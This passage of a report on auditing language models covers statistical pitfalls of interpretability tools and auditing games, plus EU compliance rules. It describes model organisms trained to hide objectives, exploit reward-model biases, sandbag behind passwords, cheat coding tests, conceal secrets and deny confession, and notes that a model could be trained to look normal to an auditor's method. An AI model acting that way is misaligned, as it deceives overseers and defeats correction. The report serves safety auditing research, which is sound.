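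Shuffling breaks the links between rows as well as columns, so it is too lenient a test when the rows are successive tokens or turns of one conversation. A random walk would pass parallel analysis easily, because its first component explains 61% of the variance, roughly 140 times the share for independent noise in the example. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives this figure. It also reports that the PCA variances of a large image network's weights during training resembled those of a random walk with drift. An auditor with sequential data can use simulated random walks as the comparison, or keep only one recording per conversation.

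An auditor who tests many components against a behaviour is also more likely to find correlations that arise by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper's example uses BERT, a small language model, with random weights. Because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of tests, some of the model's principal components had a "significant" correlation with whether film reviews were positive. An auditor who tests 50 components at each of 12 layers makes 600 comparisons, and about 30 will pass at the 5% level by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests.

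### Stability across samples and seeds

A pattern that passes the noise test may still depend on a few unusual conversations. To check, the auditor can draw a new sample of the same size from the existing conversations, allowing repeats, and run the analysis again. Doing this a few hundred times shows how much an axis or a cluster moves, and it takes little extra computation because the auditor can reuse the saved activations. The auditor should resample whole conversations, since tokens from the same conversation are too similar to count as separate evidence.

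An auditor checking an SAE also has to retrain it with different random starting weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of the features appeared in SAEs with different starting weights.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports more agreement in a smaller model. The team trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a direction within about 46 degrees of it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features appeared in nearly every SAE, while a smaller group appeared in almost none. The two studies differ in model, dictionary size and how they matched features, so an auditor can't use either percentage to predict the result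 for a new SAE.

The unstable features mattered less to the model. Switching them off damaged the reconstructions much less than switching off stable features, even when Gerasimov and colleagues switched off four times as many to allow for their lower activity. Automatic labels for unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often (39%, against 11% for stable features). But the unstable features together covered much the same region of the activation space in every SAE. When a feature doesn't reappear in a second SAE, that SAE may have divided the same region differently, so the auditor should look for a group of features that covers the region. Rare misbehaviour could also depend on a feature that hardly affects average performance, so the auditor should test unstable features further rather than ignore them.

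### Prediction on held-out data

An auditor who searches a large dictionary of features will always find one that seems to match the behaviour under investigation. Suppose the auditor has 100 transcripts and 16,384 independent features, none of which is related to the behaviour. The best feature will still have a correlation of about 0.4 with the behaviour by chance. On 100 new transcripts, the same feature's correlation would probably be close to zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that neuroscientists made a similar mistake, reporting inflated correlations between brain activity and behaviour because they had not kept their analyses independent.

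The auditor should set some data aside before the search begins, and write down the chosen feature, its label and the threshold before looking at that data. All versions of a prompt should go in the same set. If 50 transcripts come from the same prompt with different names filled in, putting half of them in each set mostly tests the finding on near-copies of the data it came from.

### Comparison with a simple baseline

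A summary can predict held-out data well and still add nothing beyond what a simpler method provides. In the AxBench comparison, a classifier that only counted words detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. An auditor should therefore compare the summary's predictions with those from response length, vocabulary, a linear probe on the raw activations, and a language model that judges the transcript. If one of these works as well, the more complex summary is hard to justify as a detector, although it may still suggest hypotheses.

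If the auditor claims that the model has learned something, the right baseline is the same network with random weights. As with SAE features, probes can succeed on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* tested this with probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT model, but the researchers could not statistically distinguish them at any layer from probes on 100 versions of the network with random weights. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the middle layers of the trained model did better than those on the random versions.

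In a third test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model. The vectors for the place names explained about 45% of the variation before any layer had processed them. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than that. Training had therefore added some information about location, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

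If the real result beats all B random versions in this control, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. An auditor who only wants to detect positive reviews does not need the control, because a detector can work even if all its information comes from the words.

Standard tests of SAEs have a similar weakness. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose feature directions had to stay close to random starting points. The table compares these SAEs with ordinary ones on activations from Gemma 2 2B.

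| Test | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Each direction started out random but could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, explained variance fell to 0.58, though the SAE still did well on some of the other tests. They present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

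A second experiment used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. High explained variance therefore gives an auditor little assurance that an SAE will reveal rare misbehaviour.

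### Intervention

A pattern can predict a behaviour without affecting it. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a study of a language model where a linear probe detected the moral framing of a question. The direction the probe found was nearly perpendicular to the one behind the model's moral judgements and had no measurable effect on them. Steering the model along a direction can reveal such cases, but a successful steering experiment is weaker evidence than it seems.

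Suppose a model computes three numbers. The first and third are copies of the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so in practice it depends only on the third. An input of 1 gives (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

A researcher now runs the model on the input 1, but replaces the activation's position along the diagonal of the first two numbers with its position for the input 5. The activation becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The edit worked only because it changed the second number, which never changes in normal use, so the result misleadingly suggests that the researcher has found where the model stores its input.

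*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) introduced this illusion and found it in real models. In one example, changing a single direction in a component's output reduced a model's preference for one answer over another by 46.7%, but replacing the whole output did not reduce it. When changing one direction has a larger effect than replacing the whole output, the edit has probably activated a pathway the model does not normally use.

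Large changes to an activation in any direction can also affect behaviour, so the auditor should steer with random directions of equal size as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) used a probe's direction to make the open model OLMo write more or fewer social events. At one strength, a random direction reduced them by 6.6 percentage points. The probe's direction had much larger effects, raising them by 23.7 points relative to the random direction and lowering them by 17.8 when reversed. *Angular Steering* (2025) found that steering with purely random directions had little or no effect in five of six models but caused erratic changes in the sixth.

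One random direction is a weak control because another might have a different effect. If the chosen direction has a larger effect than each of 19 random ones, the p-value is 0.05.

Comparing a direction with even many random ones may not be enough to show that its effect is specific to the task. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) steered two models towards a task and compared the effect with those of other directions of equal size. In Llama, the task's direction had an effect of 0.82, and no other direction exceeded 0.09. In Qwen, it had an effect of 0.54, compared with 0.18 for a random direction, but three other meaningful directions had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. An auditor who used only the random control would have wrongly concluded that the effect in Qwen was specific to the task, so directions for unrelated behaviours are a useful second control.

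The same study changed which labels the models had to use for their answers. Without steering, the models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse with the labels. The steering may therefore have favoured particular answers rather than changed how the models did the task.

A failed experiment is also hard to interpret. Deleting part of a model sometimes changes nothing because another part compensates. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites evidence that steering towards some concepts has the opposite effect. An auditor can use a well-controlled steering result to show that a direction can influence a behaviour. To argue that the model normally uses that direction, the auditor must also show that it varies with the behaviour in ordinary recordings, and that removing this natural variation weakens the behaviour.

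### Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A summary can pass all these checks on familiar data and fail on new kinds of input. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by replacing part of a model's internals with a simplified version and measuring how often the modified model's predictions still matched the original's.

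Their first models had two layers and learned to close brackets in the right order. The training data contained 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The first layer seemed to work out the nesting depth, and the second used that depth to find the match. The original models were perfect on new sentences with familiar bracket patterns and almost perfect on unfamiliar patterns. They were about 75% accurate on sentences nested more deeply than any in training.

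Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, which compares a vector for the current token with a vector for each earlier one to decide where to look. They tried three methods:

- They used singular value decomposition on 1,000 training sentences and kept only the leading directions of these vectors.
- They sorted the vectors into clusters with k-means and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster.
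- They made the model look only at the highest-scoring earlier token, instead of spreading its attention over several.

Simplified models that kept only 4 of the 32 dimensions made almost the same predictions as the originals on familiar patterns. Their predictions differed considerably on unfamiliar patterns, which the originals still handled almost perfectly. Clustering also matched the originals less well on new patterns and depths. The leading directions captured coarse properties, such as whether the depth was odd or even, but lost some of the finer detail the models needed for new sentences. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed at depths of 11 and 12 in some cases where the original succeeded.

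The third method matched the originals on everything except deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. So a summary can make a model look either less or more capable than it is. Underestimating a model is especially serious in a safety audit, because the auditor might conclude that it cannot do something dangerous when it can.

The researchers then trained four-layer models to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The gap was largest for names that had already appeared in the code. Simplifying a single attention unit, which seemed to copy earlier text, reduced agreement on these names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

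Not every change of input caused a gap. Deeper nesting in Java code made no clear difference. On a task of turning instructions into commands, the simplified models matched the originals when a verb appeared in new combinations, but did slightly worse on longer sequences. The models were very small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time, so we cannot infer from the results how large the gap would be in a frontier model.

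Friedman and colleagues think building the summary from more varied data would help in some cases, but a direction that matters only for rare inputs might still have too little variance to be included.

Later studies found related problems in much larger models. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that show whether a question is answerable. On familiar data, the best SAE features were about 80% accurate and linear probes about 90%. On new datasets, results varied widely for both. Some SAE features worked well on the new data, but the usual way of selecting features could miss them.

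*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) investigated why probes built on SAE features lose accuracy on new kinds of data. Removing the features that a language model ranked as less relevant helped a little, but most of the loss remained. The main problem seemed to be that even relevant features stopped tracking the concept on the new data.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains another way a probe can fail. If two properties always occur together in the training examples, a probe for one can succeed by detecting the other. For example, if every lie in an auditor's examples is about money, a probe for lying may detect the topic of money instead and miss lies about health.

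Other evidence is more encouraging. Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found that features from an SAE trained only on text also responded to images of the same concepts. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded to both vulnerable code and discussions of vulnerabilities. The researchers call these observations very preliminary. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) first identified internal features that affect a model's answers, then used them to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar inputs would be correct. The results on five tasks suggest that first testing which features affect the answers can make a summary more dependable.

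A pattern can predict a behaviour without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on tasks that could be solved with more than one rule. Attention patterns on familiar data predicted which rule each model would follow on new data. But removing these patterns showed that some had been suppressing the rule they predicted. An auditor could still use such a pattern as a warning sign, but using it to steer the model might make the behaviour worse.

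The best new inputs are those for which the proposed explanation and its rivals predict different results. *Position* (2026) recommends changes that preserve the supposed mechanism but break possible shortcuts. To check a direction for evaluation awareness, an auditor could use tests that look like ordinary conversations and ordinary conversations that look like tests. If the direction responds only to the artificial style of tests, it will misclassify both.

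### What a flag means when bad behaviour is rare

Even a summary that passes every check can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a method flags 90% of bad transcripts and 4% of good ones, and 1% of transcripts are bad. Out of 10,000 transcripts, 100 are bad and the method flags 90 of them. It also flags 4% of the 9,900 good ones, or 396. Only 90 of the 486 flagged transcripts, about 18.5%, are bad.

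Reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few bad transcripts. If the method caught all 100 bad transcripts, a flag would be right 20% of the time. If it still caught 90 but flagged 1% of the good transcripts instead of 4%, a flag would be right 48% of the time. Auditors therefore need an accurate estimate of the false alarm rate, which takes many ordinary transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 4% background rate comes from 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. In this example, a flag would be right 65% of the time if the rate were 0.5%, and 6% of the time if it were 14%.

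A second method can narrow the list. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 84% of the transcripts that both methods flag will be bad. But two methods that use the same activations will probably make some of the same mistakes, so a person should still read the flagged transcripts.

### What finding nothing shows

Suppose an auditor checks 300 independent transcripts and finds no cases of a behaviour. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to 10,000 cases in a million conversations. The 95% upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of transcripts, so lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 transcripts.

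The bound applies only to cases the method can detect. If the method catches half of them, the true rate could be as high as 2%, and if it catches a tenth, 10%. If it cannot detect the behaviour at all, finding nothing is not evidence that the behaviour is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a simplified stand-in for a model may produce the same output by a different computation, so a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still be present in the model.

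The samples also have to be independent and resemble the conditions the auditor cares about. If the 300 transcripts are near-copies of 10 conversations, the auditor effectively has about 10 samples, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%. If the transcripts all come from obvious tests, the bound is weak evidence about ordinary use. A developer who knows which summary an auditor will use could also train a model to look normal in that summary.

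## How well these tools find planted behaviours

In an audit game, researchers give auditors a model organism without telling them its planted flaw. The auditors investigate with a chosen set of tools and submit a report, and the researchers check whether it identifies the flaw. The researchers can repeat the game with different tools to measure how much each one helps.

People were the auditors in the early games, but expert auditors are scarce, and a person who has learned the answer to a game can't play it again. Most later games use language models as auditors, because researchers can run the same investigation many times from the same starting point and count how often it succeeds.

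### The reward-model game

Marks and colleagues (2025) designed an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Developers often train a language model using a reward model, which scores its answers. If the reward model has biases, the language model can learn to exploit them. Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this deliberately.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was first trained on made-up documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

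*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Success depended heavily on access to the training data. Anthropic says that where interpretability tools helped in earlier versions of the exercise, they did so by leading auditors back to the data behind the odd behaviour.

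Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, replaced the human teams with a language model that could chat with the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs. It often fixated on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. They had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on a new model.

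According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the automated auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, including the documents about the Oxford study, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for incriminating text. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which documents to include in the SAE's training data.

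### Playing without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the game harder by training an NLA and an SAE only on generic text. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it did not know about the original game. In different combinations, they let it talk to the target, use the NLA, use the SAE and search the training data.

To win, a report had to show that the target knew about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. The researchers added a clause to the grading rules because they found that earlier versions gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until Opus agreed with them. This agreement is somewhat weak evidence of accuracy, because they adjusted the rules using the same reports.

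Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without an NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. Such descriptions were most common at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn.

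Adding the SAE did not reliably improve the success rate of any combination of tools. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but auditors did not find one for the idea of reward-model bias. This matches the earlier failure of the SAE trained without the Oxford documents.

The NLA had an advantage here because it started as a copy of the target, which had already learned from the Oxford documents, although the NLA's own training text did not include them. A real auditor could also start from a copy of the target, but a model with a natural flaw may never have been trained on a paper describing that flaw. The NLA might then have more trouble describing it.

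NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that auditors found. They mainly helped auditors connect a behaviour to the motivation behind it.

NLAs also raised the success rate of auditors who could search all the training data. Auditors who could search only the pretraining text, which contained the Oxford documents, did well with search alone, and the NLA didn't improve their results. They did better than the auditors with all the data, who seemed to assume that the problem came from later training and mostly searched there.

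Even with an NLA, most runs failed. At a success rate of 15%, an auditor who ran 15 independent investigations would have a 91% chance of at least one success, but would still have to work out which report was right.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single target cannot show whether it works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either chat transcripts that demonstrated it or 40,000 made-up documents that described it.

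Sheshadri and colleagues also trained the models not to confess. One method trained the model to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and a stricter one also penalised confessions. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession gave 56 models. Before the training against confession, models confessed on about 9% of test prompts if they had learned the behaviour from transcripts and 51% if they had learned it from documents. The stricter training reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%.

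The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ordinary chat access and at most one extra tool. The researchers compared 13 set-ups and ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs. At the end of each run, the auditor made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

Plain questioning succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools were all black-box methods:

- Text completion, in which the model continues a piece of text without any chat formatting, reached 58.0%.
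- User sampling, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, reached 53.2%.
- Prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model finishes it, reached 51.6%.

In all three cases, a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and ran them automatically. When the auditor had the same methods without the helper, it succeeded only 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with plain questioning. The auditor never used unaided text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

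The five internal tools were an SAE, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates an activation partway through the model into the words the model would predict at that point. The table compares their average success rate with that of plain questioning.

| Source of the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation only | +6.7 percentage points |
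| Transcripts | Imitation only | Less than 1 point either way |
| Documents | Confessions also penalised | -3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Confessions also penalised | -3.8 points |

Steering towards honesty lowers these averages considerably. It made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the auditor to follow false leads. In the easiest group, at the top of the table, it scored 11 points below plain questioning, which scored 40%. The other four internal tools must therefore have averaged about 51% in that group. Activation oracles and steering towards confession were the strongest, while the SAE and the logit lens helped little.

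In the hardest group, shown at the bottom of the table, nine of the 12 extra tools, including black-box ones, did worse than plain questioning, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 points.

The SAE was still useful in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In the version trained on documents and on imitation only, the auditor found this in 1 of 16 runs with plain questioning. The SAE showed features for AI governance and regulation, which led the auditor to ask about policy and find the behaviour in 8 runs. However, the auditor succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with prefilling using a helper model.

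In another case, the target cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The SAE found features for competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, in which a tool provides relevant evidence but the auditor fails to use it.

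The researchers had already tried to make the SAE's output easier to use. They recorded activations on 50 general prompts, took the 50 strongest features at each token, and had a language model discard tokens whose top features had no common theme. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the same evidence.

AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor would flag a harmless model. Every target had a planted behaviour, the auditor knew this, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. A real auditor has to consider that the model may have no hidden behaviour.

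### Secret knowledge

An auditor may also want to find information that a model uses but does not disclose. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret while denying knowledge of it. One family gave hints about a secret word, another gave answers that assumed the user was a particular gender, and the third followed hidden instructions written in an encoded form. The first two families were based on Gemma 2 9B and the third on Llama 3.3 70B.

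Smaller language models acted as auditors and tried to guess the secret from the output of each method. They were told what kind of secret to look for, so their task was easier than in AuditBench. For the gender models, the auditors only had to choose between two answers.

Prefilling was among the best methods in all three settings. The researchers started the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and let it continue, which requires no access to the model's internals. SAEs and the logit lens, which do require that access, also consistently beat simple baselines but were less effective than prefilling.

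To choose which SAE features to show the auditor, Cywiński and colleagues used this score:

score = (average activation on the chosen tokens) × log(1/d)

Here d is how often the feature is active in general. With natural logarithms, a feature with an average activation of 2 that is active half the time scores about 1.4, while one with an average activation of 1 that is active one time in 1,000 scores about 6.9. The formula therefore favours rare features, which are more likely to reveal a secret than common ones for grammar or chat formatting.

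These black-box methods still need more access than an ordinary chat window provides. Prefilling requires control over the start of the model's answer, and user sampling requires the model to complete the user's message. An outside auditor should check whether the developer allows both.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model that sandbags, or hides its abilities during a test, could seem safer than it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether human auditors could detect sandbagging. They included harmless models to test for false accusations.

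One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on a wide range of tasks, so its wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three models were harmless, but two of them had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages.

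The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use linear probes. They then had another 80 person-hours in which they could also train the models. The table shows their estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Sandbagging? | Without training access | With training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
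| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. The rules required an estimate of at least 90% for a sandbagging model and at most 50% for a harmless one, which probably made the auditors exaggerate their confidence.

Yew shows how easily suspicion can mislead an auditor. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look larger. The auditors had Llama 3.1 8B as a trusted model for comparison. They expected Yew to be more capable because of its size, and treated its ordinary mistakes as suspicious.

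The probes gave better evidence than transcripts or prompting, at least for Cedar. The auditors had trained them to tell whether a model was playing an honest or a dishonest character from its activations. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, but the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them. The probes also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak, and could not detect Oak's sandbagging.

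Training on a single correct answer was the most effective method. It restored Cedar's performance and, in a later experiment, raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 percentage points. But it also improved some harmless models, raising Baobab's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. This makes it less dependable for detecting sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues recommend it for removing possible sandbagging instead.

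The researchers tried SAEs only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. Some of the most active features in Cedar and Oak concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal. But in the original Llama model, the most active feature on the same tests concerned refusing unethical requests, even though the model had not explicitly refused any. An auditor could easily have mistaken this for evidence of sandbagging. The researchers remained divided over whether SAEs would have helped.

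Less carefully hidden behaviour is easier to find. In a trial game with simpler models, the auditors used transcripts and prompting to catch one of two sandbagging models, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the three harmless ones. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of the two harmless models.

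### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find because researchers usually add them by briefly fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues had one language model compare another's activations before and after such training. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the first model identified the subject of the training much more accurately than prompting-based methods did.

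Comparing a model's activations before and after fine-tuning can work very well because it cancels out the differences between texts. Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector, 1 unit long, to every activation, while activations for different texts are normally about 10 units apart. An auditor who has only the fine-tuned model could easily miss this shift, and centring the data would remove it. If the auditor runs the same texts through both models and subtracts the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, only the added vector remains.

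A natural flaw might develop gradually over months of training that also changes thousands of other things. The difference between two versions of the model would then include all of those changes, and the flaw might account for very little of it. The auditor may also lack a suitable earlier version to compare.

Cywiński and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic in this respect. Their datasets for the secret word and the user's gender had only 300 and 500 main examples, so they added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. This should discourage a model from shifting all its activations towards the secret, because the shift would worsen its answers to the unrelated questions. Internal tools still beat simple baselines in these models, so their success probably did not depend entirely on obvious traces.

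Planted flaws can also make black-box tools look better than they are. Some models in AuditBench had learned about their planted behaviour from documents. Text completion with a helper model found 87% of behaviours in those trained only to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour, and 83% in those given the stricter training. Asking these models to continue a document may have drawn out what they had read.

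User sampling benefited in a similar way. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and its training examples included users who said they worked at Anthropic. When the model was made to write a user's message, the user it wrote often claimed to work there, which revealed the trigger. A model that developed the same favouritism by accident might not produce this clue.

Some natural flaws could be easier to find than planted ones. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so neither model had to reason about when to do it. If a model sandbagged as a result of its own reasoning, the plan might appear in its written reasoning, or a probe might detect a clearer internal representation of deception. But such a model might also detect and resist the auditor's methods, which neither Cedar nor Oak had learned to do.

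## Using the summaries in a compliance audit

In a compliance audit, the auditor has to show whether a developer has met specific obligations, and a regulator may later check the evidence. In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models can show that they meet their obligations under the AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security.

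*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) limits that chapter to models with systemic risk, meaning the potential of the most capable models to cause large-scale harm. Every signatory must assess four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Questions about deception, evaluation awareness or a change of persona mostly concern loss of control. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a developer complies with the Act.

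An audit of whether a hiring tool treats two groups differently would mainly concern the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems. The EU has postponed those rules until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Three standards for evidence

Under the Code, a model evaluation needs internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

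Internal validity means the results are accurate in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. The Code's examples include large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, control of confounding variables, separate training and test data, and repeated runs under different conditions. Most of the checks for noise, stability and held-out prediction help meet this standard. If an axis labelled "honesty" tracks response length instead, the result lacks internal validity.

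External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. An evaluator can support it by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from real use. For a PCA of activations, external validity depends largely on the choice of prompts.

Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. Developers can show it through independent replications, or by securely giving the data, the code and a description of the computing environment to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules. An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder should also hand over the trained dictionary, since retraining may produce different features.

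A summary can be reproducible but inaccurate. Anyone with the activations, the software and the random seed can redraw a t-SNE map exactly, but the map may still exaggerate the gap between two clusters.

The Code does not name PCA, sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders or t-SNE. The closest wording is "transparency-increasing techniques", which it lists among the examples for internal validity. The only illustration it gives is readable reasoning traces that reflect a model's inner workings. An auditor can therefore use any of the four methods but has to justify the choice.

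Signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. The Code's definition of deception includes deliberately underperforming when the model detects an evaluation. If a model shows signs of recognising tests, the developer has good reason to examine its activations as well as its answers, though the Code does not require this.

### Access, updates and records

Under the Code, the teams that evaluate a model must have adequate access to it, including access to activations, logits and gradients "as appropriate". (A gradient shows how an output would change if a number inside the model changed slightly.) The phrase "as appropriate" leaves room for argument about whether a particular audit needs activations. The Code is more specific about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

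Signatories must also bring in external evaluators who are financially independent of the developer and not under its control. These evaluators should get adequate access, information and time, on the same terms as the internal teams. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to adapt a model to an auditor's prompts.

The Code has two exceptions to this requirement. One covers developers who search early for qualified evaluators and cannot find any. They must then allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. The other covers a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model that has already been through the process. Developers can use this exception for an update, if it meets three conditions:

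- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small increases that add no material risk.
- There are no known differences between the models, including in their propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways), that could foreseeably increase the risk by a material amount.

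A table of test scores is enough for the second condition, but the third may require examining the activations. Two versions of a model can perform the same on a behavioural test even if they differ internally, as with the toxic persona feature. However, the condition covers only known differences, so a developer who investigates less may find it easier to meet. The requirement that the developer have no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has increased only partly closes this loophole.

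Signatories report their evaluations to the AI Office in a Model Report. One of the Code's examples of a reason to update the report is a material change in the model's propensities. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change.

The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The same practice would improve reports on SAE features. The texts that activate a feature most strongly often make its label look convincing, but a few random texts that activate it would show how often the label is wrong.

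Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model's release. They must also record key decisions in the risk assessment and their reasons for relying on a particular method. For a summary of activations, this record should include the choices of layer, tokens and prompts.

### Enforcement in late 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

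The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set of requests covers security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The compliance firm Nemko Digital adds that the Commission is looking at the access developers give external evaluators and how developers follow up on the evaluators' safety recommendations.

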